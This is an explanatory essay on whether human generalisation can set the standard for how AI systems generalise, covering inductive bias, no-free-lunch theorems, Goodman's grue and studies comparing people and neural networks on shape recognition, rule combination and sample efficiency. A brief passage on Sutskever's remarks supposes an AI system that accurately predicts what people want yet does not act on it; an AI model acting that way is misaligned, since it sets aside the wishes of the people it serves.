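# Whether human generalisation can serve as a standard for how AI systems should generalise

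## What generalisation is, and three ways people could set its standard

Generalisation is applying what has been learned from some cases to new ones. A child who has seen four dogs and calls a fifth animal a dog is generalising, and so is an image classifier that labels a photograph from outside its training set. Any finite set of examples can be extended to new cases in more than one way, so something besides the examples has to determine which extension is right. Many writers on AI use people as that standard. Some do so because they think people generalise unusually well, and others because they think the right extension simply is the one people would make. A more modest reason is that people may find a machine easier to predict and trust if it generalises as they do.

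### Two rules for one set of photographs

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, a proposal for training machines to extend rules as people would, Beth Barnes (2021) imagines people who want a machine to sort photographs of dogs by breed. They have one set of photographs with labels and another without. Every husky in the labelled set happens to be standing on snow, but some in the unlabelled set are standing on grass. From the labelled set, the machine could learn either that a husky is a big, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf or that a photograph shows a husky if its lower half has many white pixels. Both rules label every photograph in the first set correctly, but they give different labels to a husky on grass.

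Something close to this has happened with a real classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers chose the training photographs to produce a bad classifier, so the experiment shows that this failure can occur but not how often it does.

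The photographs of huskies on grass are *out of distribution*, meaning they differ in kind from those the system trained on. A new photograph of a husky on snow would be in distribution, and the two rules would still agree on it. An ordinary test uses photographs held back from the first set, so it would not show which rule the system had learned.

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit its data equally well. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey of research on how learning systems select their biases, cite a 1980 definition by Mitchell, which counts as bias anything that leads a learner to prefer one rule to another, apart from whether the rules fit the examples. A *prior* is an inductive bias expressed as probabilities that the learner assigns to the rules before seeing the data. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a rule h after seeing the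 labelled photographs D, written P(h | D), is proportional to P(D | h) × P(h), where P(h) is the prior and P(D | h) is the probability of those labels if the rule is true. When two rules both predict every label, P(D | h) is the same for each, so the ratio of their probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Someone who starts out thinking the wolf-like-dog rule is a thousand times more likely than the white-pixel rule will still think so after seeing ten thousand huskies on snow.

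Barnes uses the example to contrast two priors. People take it for granted that a breed's name refers to the animal in the picture, not the ground under it. Barnes thinks the architecture of a neural network probably doesn't build in that preference. A network that had learned to rely on white pixels and then failed on grass would be showing *misgeneralisation*, behaviour that fits the training cases but extends to new ones in a way the designers did not intend. Because the definition depends on what the designers intended, the field's vocabulary already gives people a role in judging generalisation, before anyone has argued that they should have one.

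### Why the examples do not settle the matter

More varied photographs would help. A single correctly labelled photograph of a husky on grass would rule out the white-pixel rule. Other rules would still fit all the photographs, though, and in a small enough case we can count them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, count the possible rules for judging bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and strong-smelling or not, which makes 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule assigns "tasty" or "not tasty" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each label the taster learns halves the number of rules that fit, leaving 2³ = 8 after five labels. The table uses the first five labels from an exercise in a university lecture, *Is Learning Feasible?* (Chan, 2020), and two patterns that fit them.

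| Hot | Bright | Strong smell | Known label | Tasty if exactly one feature is present | Tasty if an odd number of features is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| no | no | yes | tasty | tasty | tasty |
| no | yes | no | tasty | tasty | tasty |
| no | yes | yes | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| yes | no | no | tasty | tasty | tasty |
| yes | no | yes | unknown | not tasty | not tasty |
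| yes | yes | no | unknown | not tasty | not tasty |
| yes | yes | yes | unknown | not tasty | tasty |

Both patterns are easy to put into words, but they disagree about the bowl that is hot, bright and strong-smelling. Six other rules fit the same five labels. Suppose a learner guesses the three missing labels by any method. All three guesses are right under one of the eight rules, two are right under three rules, one is right under another three, and none is right under the last. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct guesses over eight rules, or 1.5 out of 3 on average, so a careful learner does no better on average than a coin toss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use six labels, which leave four rules, and again half the guesses are correct on average.

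Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result, one of a family that goes by the name of no-free-lunch theorems. Take any learning algorithm A, meaning any function that turns a set S of labelled examples into a rule. Allow two possible labels, count a wrong label as one error and a right label as none, and score the algorithm only on inputs outside S. Then average over every possible true rule f, with equal weight for each:

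average over f of [error of A(S) on inputs outside S] = 1/2

The equation holds for every A and for every training set that leaves some input unseen. Wolpert's version also covers cases where the features determine only the probability of each label. Cross-validation is the standard practice of testing several algorithms on held-back data and keeping the one with the fewest errors. The equation implies that, on this average, cross-validation does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one with the most errors.

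Some ways of learning can still be better than others, because in the world where people and machines learn, not every possible rule is equally likely. The average gives every rule the same weight, and almost all rules have no pattern. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis in which Rao and colleagues showed that averaging in this way amounts to assuming a random universe where learning is impossible. Anyone who treats the eight surviving oatmeal rules as equally likely has already assumed that five tastings carry no information about the remaining three kinds of bowl.

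Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution, but he also holds that the real world's non-uniformity does not by itself favour any particular algorithm. How well a learner does depends on its fit with the problems it meets, and a world that was non-uniform in a different way would favour a different bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has misplaced the burden of proof, since he has given no reason to start from a uniform distribution. They also doubt whether probabilities for whole learning situations mean anything. They keep a weaker claim, which needs no average, that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

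The weaker statement is enough for the question about huskies. Every learner of this kind has an inductive bias, which has to come from somewhere other than the examples at hand. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that somebody has chosen, and that the justification for using these algorithms is relative to that model. People are one possible source of the model.

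The leading alternative to a human standard is simplicity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures the simplicity of a dataset by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Random data almost never compress. The chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than a random string of bits can output it is below one in 500,000. The labels of real datasets, however, compress a good deal. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, even well outside the domains engineers designed them for. The researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into the form of images, fed them to networks built for vision, and could still prove useful limits on the networks' error. Untrained language models with random weights also favoured simple number sequences.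 A bias towards simplicity, which does not refer to people, thus accounts for a good part of the success of machine learning.

It does not resolve the husky example, because Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the problem they address from a model's failure on out-of-distribution cases, and a husky on grass is one of those. A rule about white pixels is, if anything, shorter to write as a program than a rule about the animal. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024), a review of the subject from both AI and cognitive science, mentions a similar case, in which a classifier learns to tell oranges from avocados by colour alone, and notes that some researchers call this a simplicity bias. What counts as simple is also unclear, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language.

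The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a problem of this kind in the 1950s. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet the two hypotheses conflict over any emerald first examined after t. The date in the definition of "grue" does not by itself make the word artificial, because a language could start from "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green), and its speakers would need a date to define "green". Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that this perfect symmetry undoes whatever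 was new in Goodman's riddle. Even if Norton is right, the older problem remains that a past pattern can continue in many different ways.

### Three claims about people

The *comparative claim* is that people generalise unusually well by a measure defined without reference to people. One such measure is *sample efficiency*, how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Another is accuracy on out-of-distribution cases where the correct answer does not depend on human opinion. Ilievski and colleagues make such a claim when they write that people excel at learning from a few examples, recombining familiar parts, and coping with noise and changes in the kind of data they meet. They credit this to strong common-sense priors that people get from evolution, experience or both, and contrast it with the statistical AI systems of 2024. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner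 generalises well when performance is averaged over all possible rules. That includes people so far as their reasoning is a fixed function from examples to conclusions, though Sterkenburg and Grünwald leave open whether everyday reasoning is. The comparative claim therefore has to be about a particular range of problems, which whoever makes the claim should name. It would count against the claim if another learner, with the same data and comparable earlier experience, did at least as well as people.

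The *defining claim* is that correct generalisation is, by definition, the generalisation people would make or endorse. This fits breed names well. If everyone used the word "husky" differently, no further fact in nature would show that they had its meaning wrong. Goodman's answer to his riddle is similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "green" is preferable to "grue" because it is better entrenched. People have used it, and words that apply to the same things, in many more past predictions. When two hypotheses have equally good records, the one with the better-entrenched words overrides the other. This answer relies on what people have done rather than what they would endorse if asked, so it is not quite an instance of the defining claim. There would be a strong objection to the defining claim if, in some clear case, the relevant people all endorsed a wrong generalisation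 under whatever conditions the claim sets.

The *practical claim* is that AI systems should generalise as people do because people can then predict and trust them. Ilievski and colleagues come close to this claim. They call alignment, by which they mean making AI systems act according to people's preferences, essential for effective human-AI teams, and they describe the different ways in which people and machines generalise as a crucial aspect of it. They note that machines can behave very differently from what people expect on out-of-distribution cases, and that in many domains human-AI teams still do worse than the best machine or the best person working alone. Evidence that people can predict and rely on systems that generalise quite differently from themselves would count against the claim. An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues bears on this, though they say their sample was small.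 They showed people ten predictions from their wolf-and-husky classifier, two of them wrong, and asked whether they trusted it. Trust fell substantially when the same people then saw explanations showing which parts of the image had driven the predictions. Information about the classifier corrected people's trust even though the classifier still generalised as badly as before, which suggests that a system need not generalise as people do for their trust in it to be well founded.

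Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. Suppose a psychologist finds that people need very few trials to learn which stacks of blocks will topple. She has a reason to accept the comparative claim for that task, but no reason to accept the defining claim, since gravity determines which stacks fall. If she wanted a machine to inspect buildings, she might well choose one that was more accurate than people, even if it made mistakes where people wouldn't expect them.

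A lawyer might hold only the defining claim. He thinks that whether a bylaw against vehicles in the park covers electric scooters depends only on what the community would endorse after thinking about it. He may also think that people learn slowly and need dozens of cases before their verdicts settle. People may be unable to predict today a verdict they would endorse only after long thought, so the defining claim does not imply the practical claim.

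Someone can also accept the practical claim without accepting the others. The designer of a warehouse robot may want it to stop where the workers expect it to stop, while believing that the workers are poor judges of which shelf is about to give way, and that what happens to the shelf determines whether they are right.

The defining claim also makes the comparative claim harder to support. If the correct extension is by definition the one people would make, people score full marks on any test of it, and their score is no evidence of skill. Evidence for the comparative claim has to come from tasks where something other than how people generalise determines the right answer.

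### Which people, and which part of generalising

All three claims refer to "people", but people do not all extend a rule in the same way. The rule about big fluffy dogs that look like wolves fits Alaskan malamutes about as well as it fits huskies. An ordinary person who had learned the rule from Barnes's photographs would probably call a malamute a husky, as would most ordinary people, but a breeder would not. Most of that majority would withdraw the judgement if they were told about malamutes. So an individual, an expert, a majority and people after reflection can give different standards even for dogs, where nobody has much at stake, and people disagree far more about values.

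Barnes's post contains at least three candidates for the standard. The first is the labeller as she is now, who is familiar with dogs but cannot tell all the breeds apart. The second is the same labeller as she would be if she had looked at every photograph in the labelled set. The proposal aims at the answers this second person would give, but she does not exist, and a large enough dataset would have too many photographs for anyone to look at. Barnes hopes that AI assistance will help people work through material that is too much for anyone to read. That introduces a third candidate, a person with more time, information and help than anyone now has, including help from AI. The judgement such a person would reach is an *amplified judgement*.

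Goodman's work contains another idealisation, which John Rawls later named *reflective equilibrium*. People reach it when they have adjusted their general rules and their particular judgements until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Goodman thought people justify their rules of inference by making these adjustments, and that there is no further justification.

It matters which of these a writer means, because the claims call for different ones. Tests of the comparative claim measure actual people, usually whoever volunteered for the experiment. The practical claim concerns the people who will work with the system, such as nurses or pilots. They have to predict what it will do with the knowledge they have, so an idealised judge is no use for this claim. The defining claim is hard to believe if the standard is actual individuals, because they make mistakes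 that they themselves would admit to. Ilievski and colleagues give stereotyping as an example of how people overgeneralise. Making the judge more ideal makes the defining claim more believable, but it also makes it harder to find out what the judge would decide.

Even one person's standard can change. Ilievski and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov's finding that people may call the same cup a bowl in the context of soup and a vase in the context of flowers. They add that human intentions are not always well formed or stable, and that an AI system may alter them through the information it provides. The system would then help shape the standard people use to judge it.

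The word "generalisation" is also ambiguous, and Ilievski and colleagues separate three senses of it. It can mean a *process*, which is either forming general concepts and rules from examples or stretching or adapting a rule that a person already has to fit new situations. It can mean the *product* of that process, such as a definition, a typical example, a stored set of cases or a probability distribution. It can also mean an *operator*, which is the product applied to new data. In the husky case, the process is whatever goes on in a person as she looks through the labelled photographs, the product is her idea of a husky, and the operator is that idea as she uses it to label the dogs on grass. Asking machines to generalise "as people do" could therefore mean asking them to match people in how they learn, in what they learn, or in how they apply it.

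For human-AI teams, Ilievski and colleagues think it is enough for the results to match, even if the processes differ. This is sensible, since nobody understands the human process well enough to copy it. But they also argue that people and machines arrive at different products because they use different processes, and that these products generalise differently. The two claims are compatible, but together they make a match hard to check, because an examiner can compare a person's labels with a machine's only on the cases she tries. As in the oatmeal example, two rules that agree on five kinds of bowl may disagree on any of the other three, and a machine that has matched people on every test photograph may still be counting white pixels. To have grounds for confidence about the cases she has not tried, the examiner needs some assumption about what the machine has learned or how it learned it.

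## How well people generalise compared with current AI systems

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence and earlier worked at OpenAI, said in November 2025 that AI models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He called this "super obvious" in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), but gave no measurements. He was puzzled that models did so well on difficult tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. He described asking a model to fix a bug in some code. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that one out, it brings back the first.

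Sutskever suspects that AI companies, without quite meaning to, train their models for the tests. Much recent training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, receives scores, and is adjusted to score higher. People who want good test results at a product's launch may choose training problems that resemble the tests. A model trained this way would score well, but if it generalised poorly, it would be much less capable at everything else.

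Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so. But if heavy drilling on one kind of problem produces narrow skill in people too, then part of the models' weakness at generalising may come from how companies train them and not from how they learn. When Patel asked what the second student had before starting the 100 hours, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor, and said he had known such a student when he was an undergraduate.

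Patel complained separately that models need far more data than people do and that they are harder to teach. A senior researcher can train a junior one by talking to them and showing them code, without devising a scored exercise for every stage. Sutskever again gave informal evidence about the amount of data. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of what a model trains on and knows much less, but he thought the fifteen-year-old knows it more deeply and does not make the mistakes that models make. A teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice. He allowed that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have played that role. He took this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

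Patel remarked that models already beat the average person at language, mathematics and coding. That does not refute Sutskever, because a model can be better at mathematics than almost anyone and still have needed far more practice than a person would. A high score on a mathematics test, by a person or a model, is therefore weak evidence about generalisation unless we know what the test-taker had practised.

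Sutskever also connected generalisation with human values. He suggested that AI systems' abilities to learn those values and to pursue them are both fragile, and asked, "Are these not all instances of unreliable generalization?" If they are, understanding what makes people generalise reliably might also make AI systems safer. He said that questions such as what would happen if generalisation were much better can't yet be answered. The connection is therefore a conjecture, and it assumes that the same ability serves for both facts and values. A system could accurately predict what people would want in an unfamiliar situation and still not act on its prediction. Sutskever also has a commercial stake, since his company is pursuing ideas about generalisation that he declined to describe in detail.

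### Learning from little data

To compare sample efficiency fairly, an experimenter would give people and machines the same amount of data. The BabyLM challenge, a competition in which language models learn from 10 million or 100 million words, goes some way towards this. If a child heard 20,000 words a day, an illustrative round figure, she would hear 10 million words in about 16 months and 100 million in just under 14 years. A model that stays within these limits has learned from no more language than a child could plausibly have heard.

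Even so, the child and the model have not had the same data. The child hears words while seeing what they refer to, and other people respond to what she says. A model that fell short of her after 100 million words of text might have lacked that kind of experience, rather than the ability to learn from it. If a model matched her on grammar, that would count against the comparative claim for grammar, but it would be little evidence of whether the model could follow a story or learn to drive.

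Psychologists often avoid differences in experience by inventing materials that nobody has encountered before. In *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization and Distinguish It From Generalization in Machines?*, a review of such experiments, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) describe some very fast learning. After listening to three-syllable sequences in which the third syllable repeats the first, seven-month-old infants recognise the same pattern in new syllables. Adults who learn a rule about one conspicuous feature usually apply it correctly to new objects straight away.

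But how quickly people learn depends heavily on the task. When the correct rule combines several features in a complicated way, people may need thousands of examples with feedback to get close to it, and some settle on a simple rule that is wrong. Thalmann and Schulz think people learn the easy tasks quickly because a lifetime of experience has taught them which features are likely to matter. On that view, a person's sample efficiency varies from task to task. Someone who learns a rule about noses from five faces has also been looking at faces for decades, and the count of five examples doesn't include that experience.

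### Recognising objects from their outlines

Vision researchers have compared people and machines on unfamiliar inputs more thoroughly. They typically test a network that labels ordinary photographs accurately on pictures in which some of the usual clues are missing or misleading. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), an early example, concluded that networks trained to recognise objects pick up short stretches of edge and how neighbouring stretches relate, but do not appear to represent the shape of the whole object. Surface texture seemed to be as strong a clue for these networks as shape.

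In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger comparison in the journal *iScience*. According to the news agency dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of widely varying design and training. Some pictures were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which kept the inner details but removed the usual outline.

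No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. When the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses, people could still name the animals and objects easily, but most of the networks failed completely, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematode worms. Networks that had learned from pictures together with text were closer to people overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disturbed or was the only clue. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) reports He's conclusion that current vision models do not fully resemble people, despite having trained on huge numbers of photographs that people took.

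The experiment with crosses gives weaker evidence than the one with silhouettes that people generalise better than networks. A black silhouette of a cat contains only the cat's outline, so "cat" is the only good answer. When the outline is filled with small crosses, "chain mail" also describes something in the picture, though people consider that aspect unimportant. A network that gives this answer differs from people, but calling the answer an error assumes that the outline is what matters.

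*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (*PLOS ONE*, 2026) used computer models of objects to make pictures in which the shape belonged to one category and the surface texture to another. The table gives the results, as percentages, for pictures without shading or other signs of depth.

| | Correct by shape | Correct by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 56% |
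| Five top-performing networks, on average | 35% | 27% |

The researchers told people whether to go by shape or by texture, but they gave the networks no instruction and recorded how much probability each one assigned to the two categories. They argue that this difference cannot explain the gap, because people's score for shape alone was higher than the networks' score for shape and texture together, which was 61%. This is a good reply, but the same scores show that a preference for texture was not the networks' main problem. The networks identified neither category in nearly two-fifths of the trials, and when they were right, they were right by shape slightly more often than by texture.

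Some networks do much better when the outline is merely incomplete. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people and 1,038 networks had to recognise objects such as bananas and shovels from highly fragmented black-and-white pictures. Ferra.ru's *Учёные объяснили, почему человек лучше ИИ распознаёт объекты по фрагментам* appears to report the same experiment. Sometimes only 35% of the outline remained. People stayed accurate, but many of the networks made mistakes or guessed. The exceptions were networks trained on enormous collections of images and then trained further for the task, which came close to the human level. People tended to join fragments that pointed in the same direction, and some networks that had learned to do the same also improved. The researchers think that people learn this ability through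 experience and are not born with it.

The human advantage over networks on broken outlines may be partly an advantage in data. Herzog and colleagues note that people have relied on outlines in pictures from cave paintings to modern cartoons. Adults are therefore familiar with line drawings, which may be very new to a network that has seen only photographs. In that case, more training would close the gap, but needing the extra data would itself count against the networks' sample efficiency.

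In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026), who works at the chip company BrainChip, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks prefer texture because of their structure, and that neither more data nor more varied data will remove this preference. These networks apply small filters across an image and pass the results in one direction, from input to output. The argument is compatible with the results on broken outlines if the networks that came close to people had a different structure. Kayyam describes the research on shape and texture as split and unresolved, and attributes much of the apparent conflict to differences in method. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also attributes brittle performance to local shortcuts, but proposes systems that combine local texture with overall shape, on the grounds that a choice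 between the two would be artificial.

### Recombining known parts

Someone who has learned two rules separately can often work out what happens when both apply. Thalmann and Schulz cite a 2023 experiment by Jagadish and colleagues in which people pressed keys to earn rewards. In some rounds the rewards followed a straight line across the keys, and in others they followed a repeating pattern. People then faced a new task in which each key's reward was the sum of its rewards under the two rules. To illustrate, if four keys give rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8 under the first rule and 5, 0, 5 and 0 under the second, their combined rewards are 7, 4, 11 and 8. The third key is now the best, although the fourth was best under the first rule alone. People did remarkably well on their first attempt at the combined task, having practised only the separate rules.

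Critics long held that neural networks could not generalise in this way. Thalmann and Schulz agree that traditional networks could not apply an abstract pattern to features that had not varied during training. They cite one paper as evidence that this has changed, Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023). Meta-learning means training a system on many related tasks so that it gets better at learning the next one. Thalmann and Schulz write that newer approaches of this kind mimic human generalisation and sometimes do better than people.

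This result is now three years old, and it matters mainly for the old argument about what neural networks can do in principle. If a neural network can recombine familiar parts as well as people do, then neural networks are not inherently incapable of it. The result does not show that a model acquires the skill from ordinary training, because meta-learning prepares a network for the kind of problem it will face. People may have had similar preparation from years of school and conversation.

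Researchers have since tested whether general-purpose models can use abstract rules across different kinds of input. In a study published in early 2025, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues gave tasks to models that handle both text and images. The tasks included intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects will move or fall, and intuitive psychology, the everyday sense of what other people want and believe. According to Thalmann and Schulz, the models did significantly worse than people on every task.

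### Where people fail and machines do as well or better

Thalmann and Schulz doubt that people are simply good at generalising. They propose that people generalise in three ways, and they argue from people's mistakes that each person chooses among them systematically.

People can use a simple rule to classify new things. Someone learning to tell two families apart may put every small-nosed face in the first family, or only the small-nosed faces that also have red hair. They can also judge a new face by its overall similarity to all the faces they remember. Roger Shepard showed in 1987 that people are more likely to treat two things as the same the more similar they seem, provided that the experimenter measures perceived similarity rather than physical quantities. For example, two notes an octave apart sound alike although their frequencies are far apart. People tend to begin with a simple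 rule and rely more on remembered examples as they see the same ones again.

The third way is to apply an abstract rule, which carries over to things with quite different features. In one experiment, people learned that three bars formed one category when their lengths increased in order and another when they did not, then applied the same distinction to circles that differed in brightness. Infants who recognise a pattern in new syllables do something similar, as do mathematicians who use variables to derive a general law.

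People who use simple rules can make mistakes when the right answer depends on two features at once. Suppose that each object has a width and a height, both between 0 and 1, and belongs to Category 1 if it is wider than it is tall. If all combinations are equally common, someone who puts everything wider than 1/2 in Category 1 will classify 75% of objects correctly. Adding a cut-off for height can raise this to 83% at most. A person can therefore do fairly well with the wrong kind of rule and have little reason to abandon it.

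In 2014 Vermaercke and colleagues trained people and rats on a task of this type and on one that a simple rule could solve. With enough training, both species learned both tasks equally well. When tested on objects they had not seen before, the rats did about as well on one task as on the other. People kept up their performance on the task with a simple rule, but did much worse on the one that needed both features. In a similar experiment by Donkin and colleagues in 2015, about a third of the participants relied on a simple rule even though it plainly did not fit the categories best.

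People oversimplify numerical relationships too. They learn straight-line relationships faster than curved ones, and they sometimes treat a curve as a straight line. When people learn how the dose of a poison relates to the severity of symptoms, they accurately predict the symptoms for doses between those they have seen. Their predictions for doses outside that range are less reliable but still better than chance.

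Sutskever complains that a model can become excellent at programming contests without becoming a good programmer. The human failure that bears most directly on this complaint comes from attempts to train people's mental abilities. People who practise a task that uses working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind for a short time, improve a great deal at that task but not at very similar tasks they haven't practised. This is surprising because people with good working memory also tend to be good at reasoning, which suggests that training one might help the other.

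Thalmann and Schulz attribute both the successes and the failures to what people learn while working on a task. People first have to guess which features matter, and can be slow to recover from a wrong guess. When an experimenter changes which features are relevant, people find it hard to stop attending to the old ones. With practice, they also come to represent the relevant objects more precisely and to group items that often occur together. What they have learned helps with a new task if the same representations are useful there. Someone who learns the flute, for example, gains an understanding of musical notes that also helps with the piano.

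None of the three ways of generalising is unique to people. Neural networks tend to classify new objects by their similarity to ones they have already processed, and they also use rules. Thalmann and Schulz write that modern networks do better than people at identifying and categorising objects, learning numerical relationships and choosing actions for reward. Networks can also adjust immediately to whichever features reduce their errors, without first forming a hypothesis, and can track far more features than a person can attend to.

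Thalmann and Schulz's claim that networks recognise objects better than people do rests on different pictures from those in the silhouette studies, so the two do not necessarily conflict. Networks do extremely well, and their advantage over people is clearest, when the test photographs share the statistical patterns of the training photographs. The human advantage is clearest when the usual background or texture is gone. Thalmann and Schulz themselves point out that noise too faint for people to notice can upset a network's recognition, and that a network may recognise cows only because they usually appear against green, which is the same problem as in the husky example.

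Thalmann and Schulz also wrote that most AI systems handled only one kind of input, whereas people do reasonably well across pictures, sounds and language. They added that people learn about an object by walking around it and using it for different purposes, which may give them a different internal representation from a network's, even when both give the same answers. Researchers disagree about how far, if at all, AI systems form internal models of the world.

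### How current the comparisons are

Some of these results are probably out of date. Most AI systems may have handled a single kind of input when Thalmann and Schulz were writing, but the leading general-purpose models now accept both text and images. The models that did worse than people at intuitive physics and psychology date from 2024 or earlier, so we cannot infer from that result how a model from late 2026 would do. Sutskever's example of the returning bug is also about 2025 models, and a programmer today might not be able to reproduce it.

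The results on silhouettes are more recent, published in 2026, but the more than 200 networks tested probably include many older ones. The failure on silhouettes is harder to dismiss because all the networks failed, across many designs and training methods. However, these were vision networks, not the largest general-purpose models, and the results on broken outlines give some reason to expect that networks with more training data would narrow the gap.

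Experiments have shown that people prefer rules that are too simple and carry little over from one memory exercise to another. These findings do not depend on which AI system people are compared with. The claim that people generalise better than AI systems is therefore more plausible for particular abilities, such as recognising a cat from its outline or combining two rules after practising each alone, than for generalisation as a whole. Sutskever's argument about safety depends on people extending values to new situations more reliably than machines do, which none of these experiments tested.

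## Whether the comparisons favour people by design

When people beat machines at an unfamiliar task, they may have generalised better, or the test may have suited them. An experimenter can favour people by ignoring what they learned before the test, by building a test world that works as people expect, by keeping only tasks people can do, or by comparing machines with an idealised person. Each of these would weaken the claim that people generalise better, some more than others.

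### Evolution and experience as prior training

Machines usually look terrible in comparisons of sample efficiency. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) gives two comparisons that critics of neural networks rely on. Networks that label images commonly train on ImageNet, which contains 14 million labelled pictures. The Go-playing program AlphaGo learned from over 160,000 recorded games and then played more than 100 million against itself, whereas its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life.

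Buckner argues that these comparisons undercount the examples people have seen. Suppose a baby plays with a new toy for ten minutes. That seems like one example, but the baby sees the toy from many angles, and human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and may recombine them. Recordings from sleeping rats show their brains simulating routes through a maze that they never took while awake. Buckner thinks a fair count for the toy might be tens of thousands of examples.

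A baby who saw ten images a second for twelve waking hours a day would see as many images as ImageNet contains, 14 million, in about a month. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because nobody labels the baby's images and most are nearly identical to the one before. But the calculation shows how much the comparison depends on the method of counting.

Evolution adds experience that nobody can count. Buckner describes natural selection as trial and error on many millions of our ancestors, which shaped the body, the senses and the chemistry of the brain as well as any rules for learning. On this view, a newborn resembles a network that has already had a lot of training. But Buckner also argues that the genome probably has room only for general principles of wiring, not for specific knowledge such as how people form handwritten characters. An adult who can copy an unfamiliar character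 after seeing it once must have learned most of what she knows about pen strokes from years of reading and writing.

The best reply is that a bias people inherit still counts as a bias, and engineers could build it into a machine. They have already done this in a small way with convolutional networks, whose design was partly inspired by the anatomy of the brain. These networks detect a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in an image. A network's correct label for a new photograph is just as correct when an engineer built in this bias. Likewise, whether a person's habit of looking at the animal came from evolution or from childhood doesn't matter when we are deciding whose label to trust for a husky on grass.

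The objection therefore weakens claims about learning speed more than claims about the quality of what people end up believing. It is a problem for Sutskever's suggestion that people simply have better learning machinery, since he was comparing amounts of practice. The reply also depends on whether anyone can identify the human bias well enough to copy it. If the only way to reproduce it is to train a machine on a comparable amount of experience, the machine's need for that data is not evidence that it learns less efficiently than people and their ancestors did.

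### Test worlds that work as people expect

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's expectations help them play a video game. The researchers designed a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They redrew the game in several ways without changing its underlying structure or the shortest route to the door. For each version they recruited 120 new players online, asked them to finish as quickly as possible, and told them nothing about the goal.

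| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the key, door, enemy and other objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream in place of enemies and spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
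| Decoy blocks hide where the plain blocks that matter are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these kinds of information about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original version, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty, because some people quit and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes.

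The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or what the player could walk on made no significant difference to the program's performance. It needed more moves, nearly twice as many, only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to the program's convolutional network, which was already biased towards treating similar-looking things the same way.

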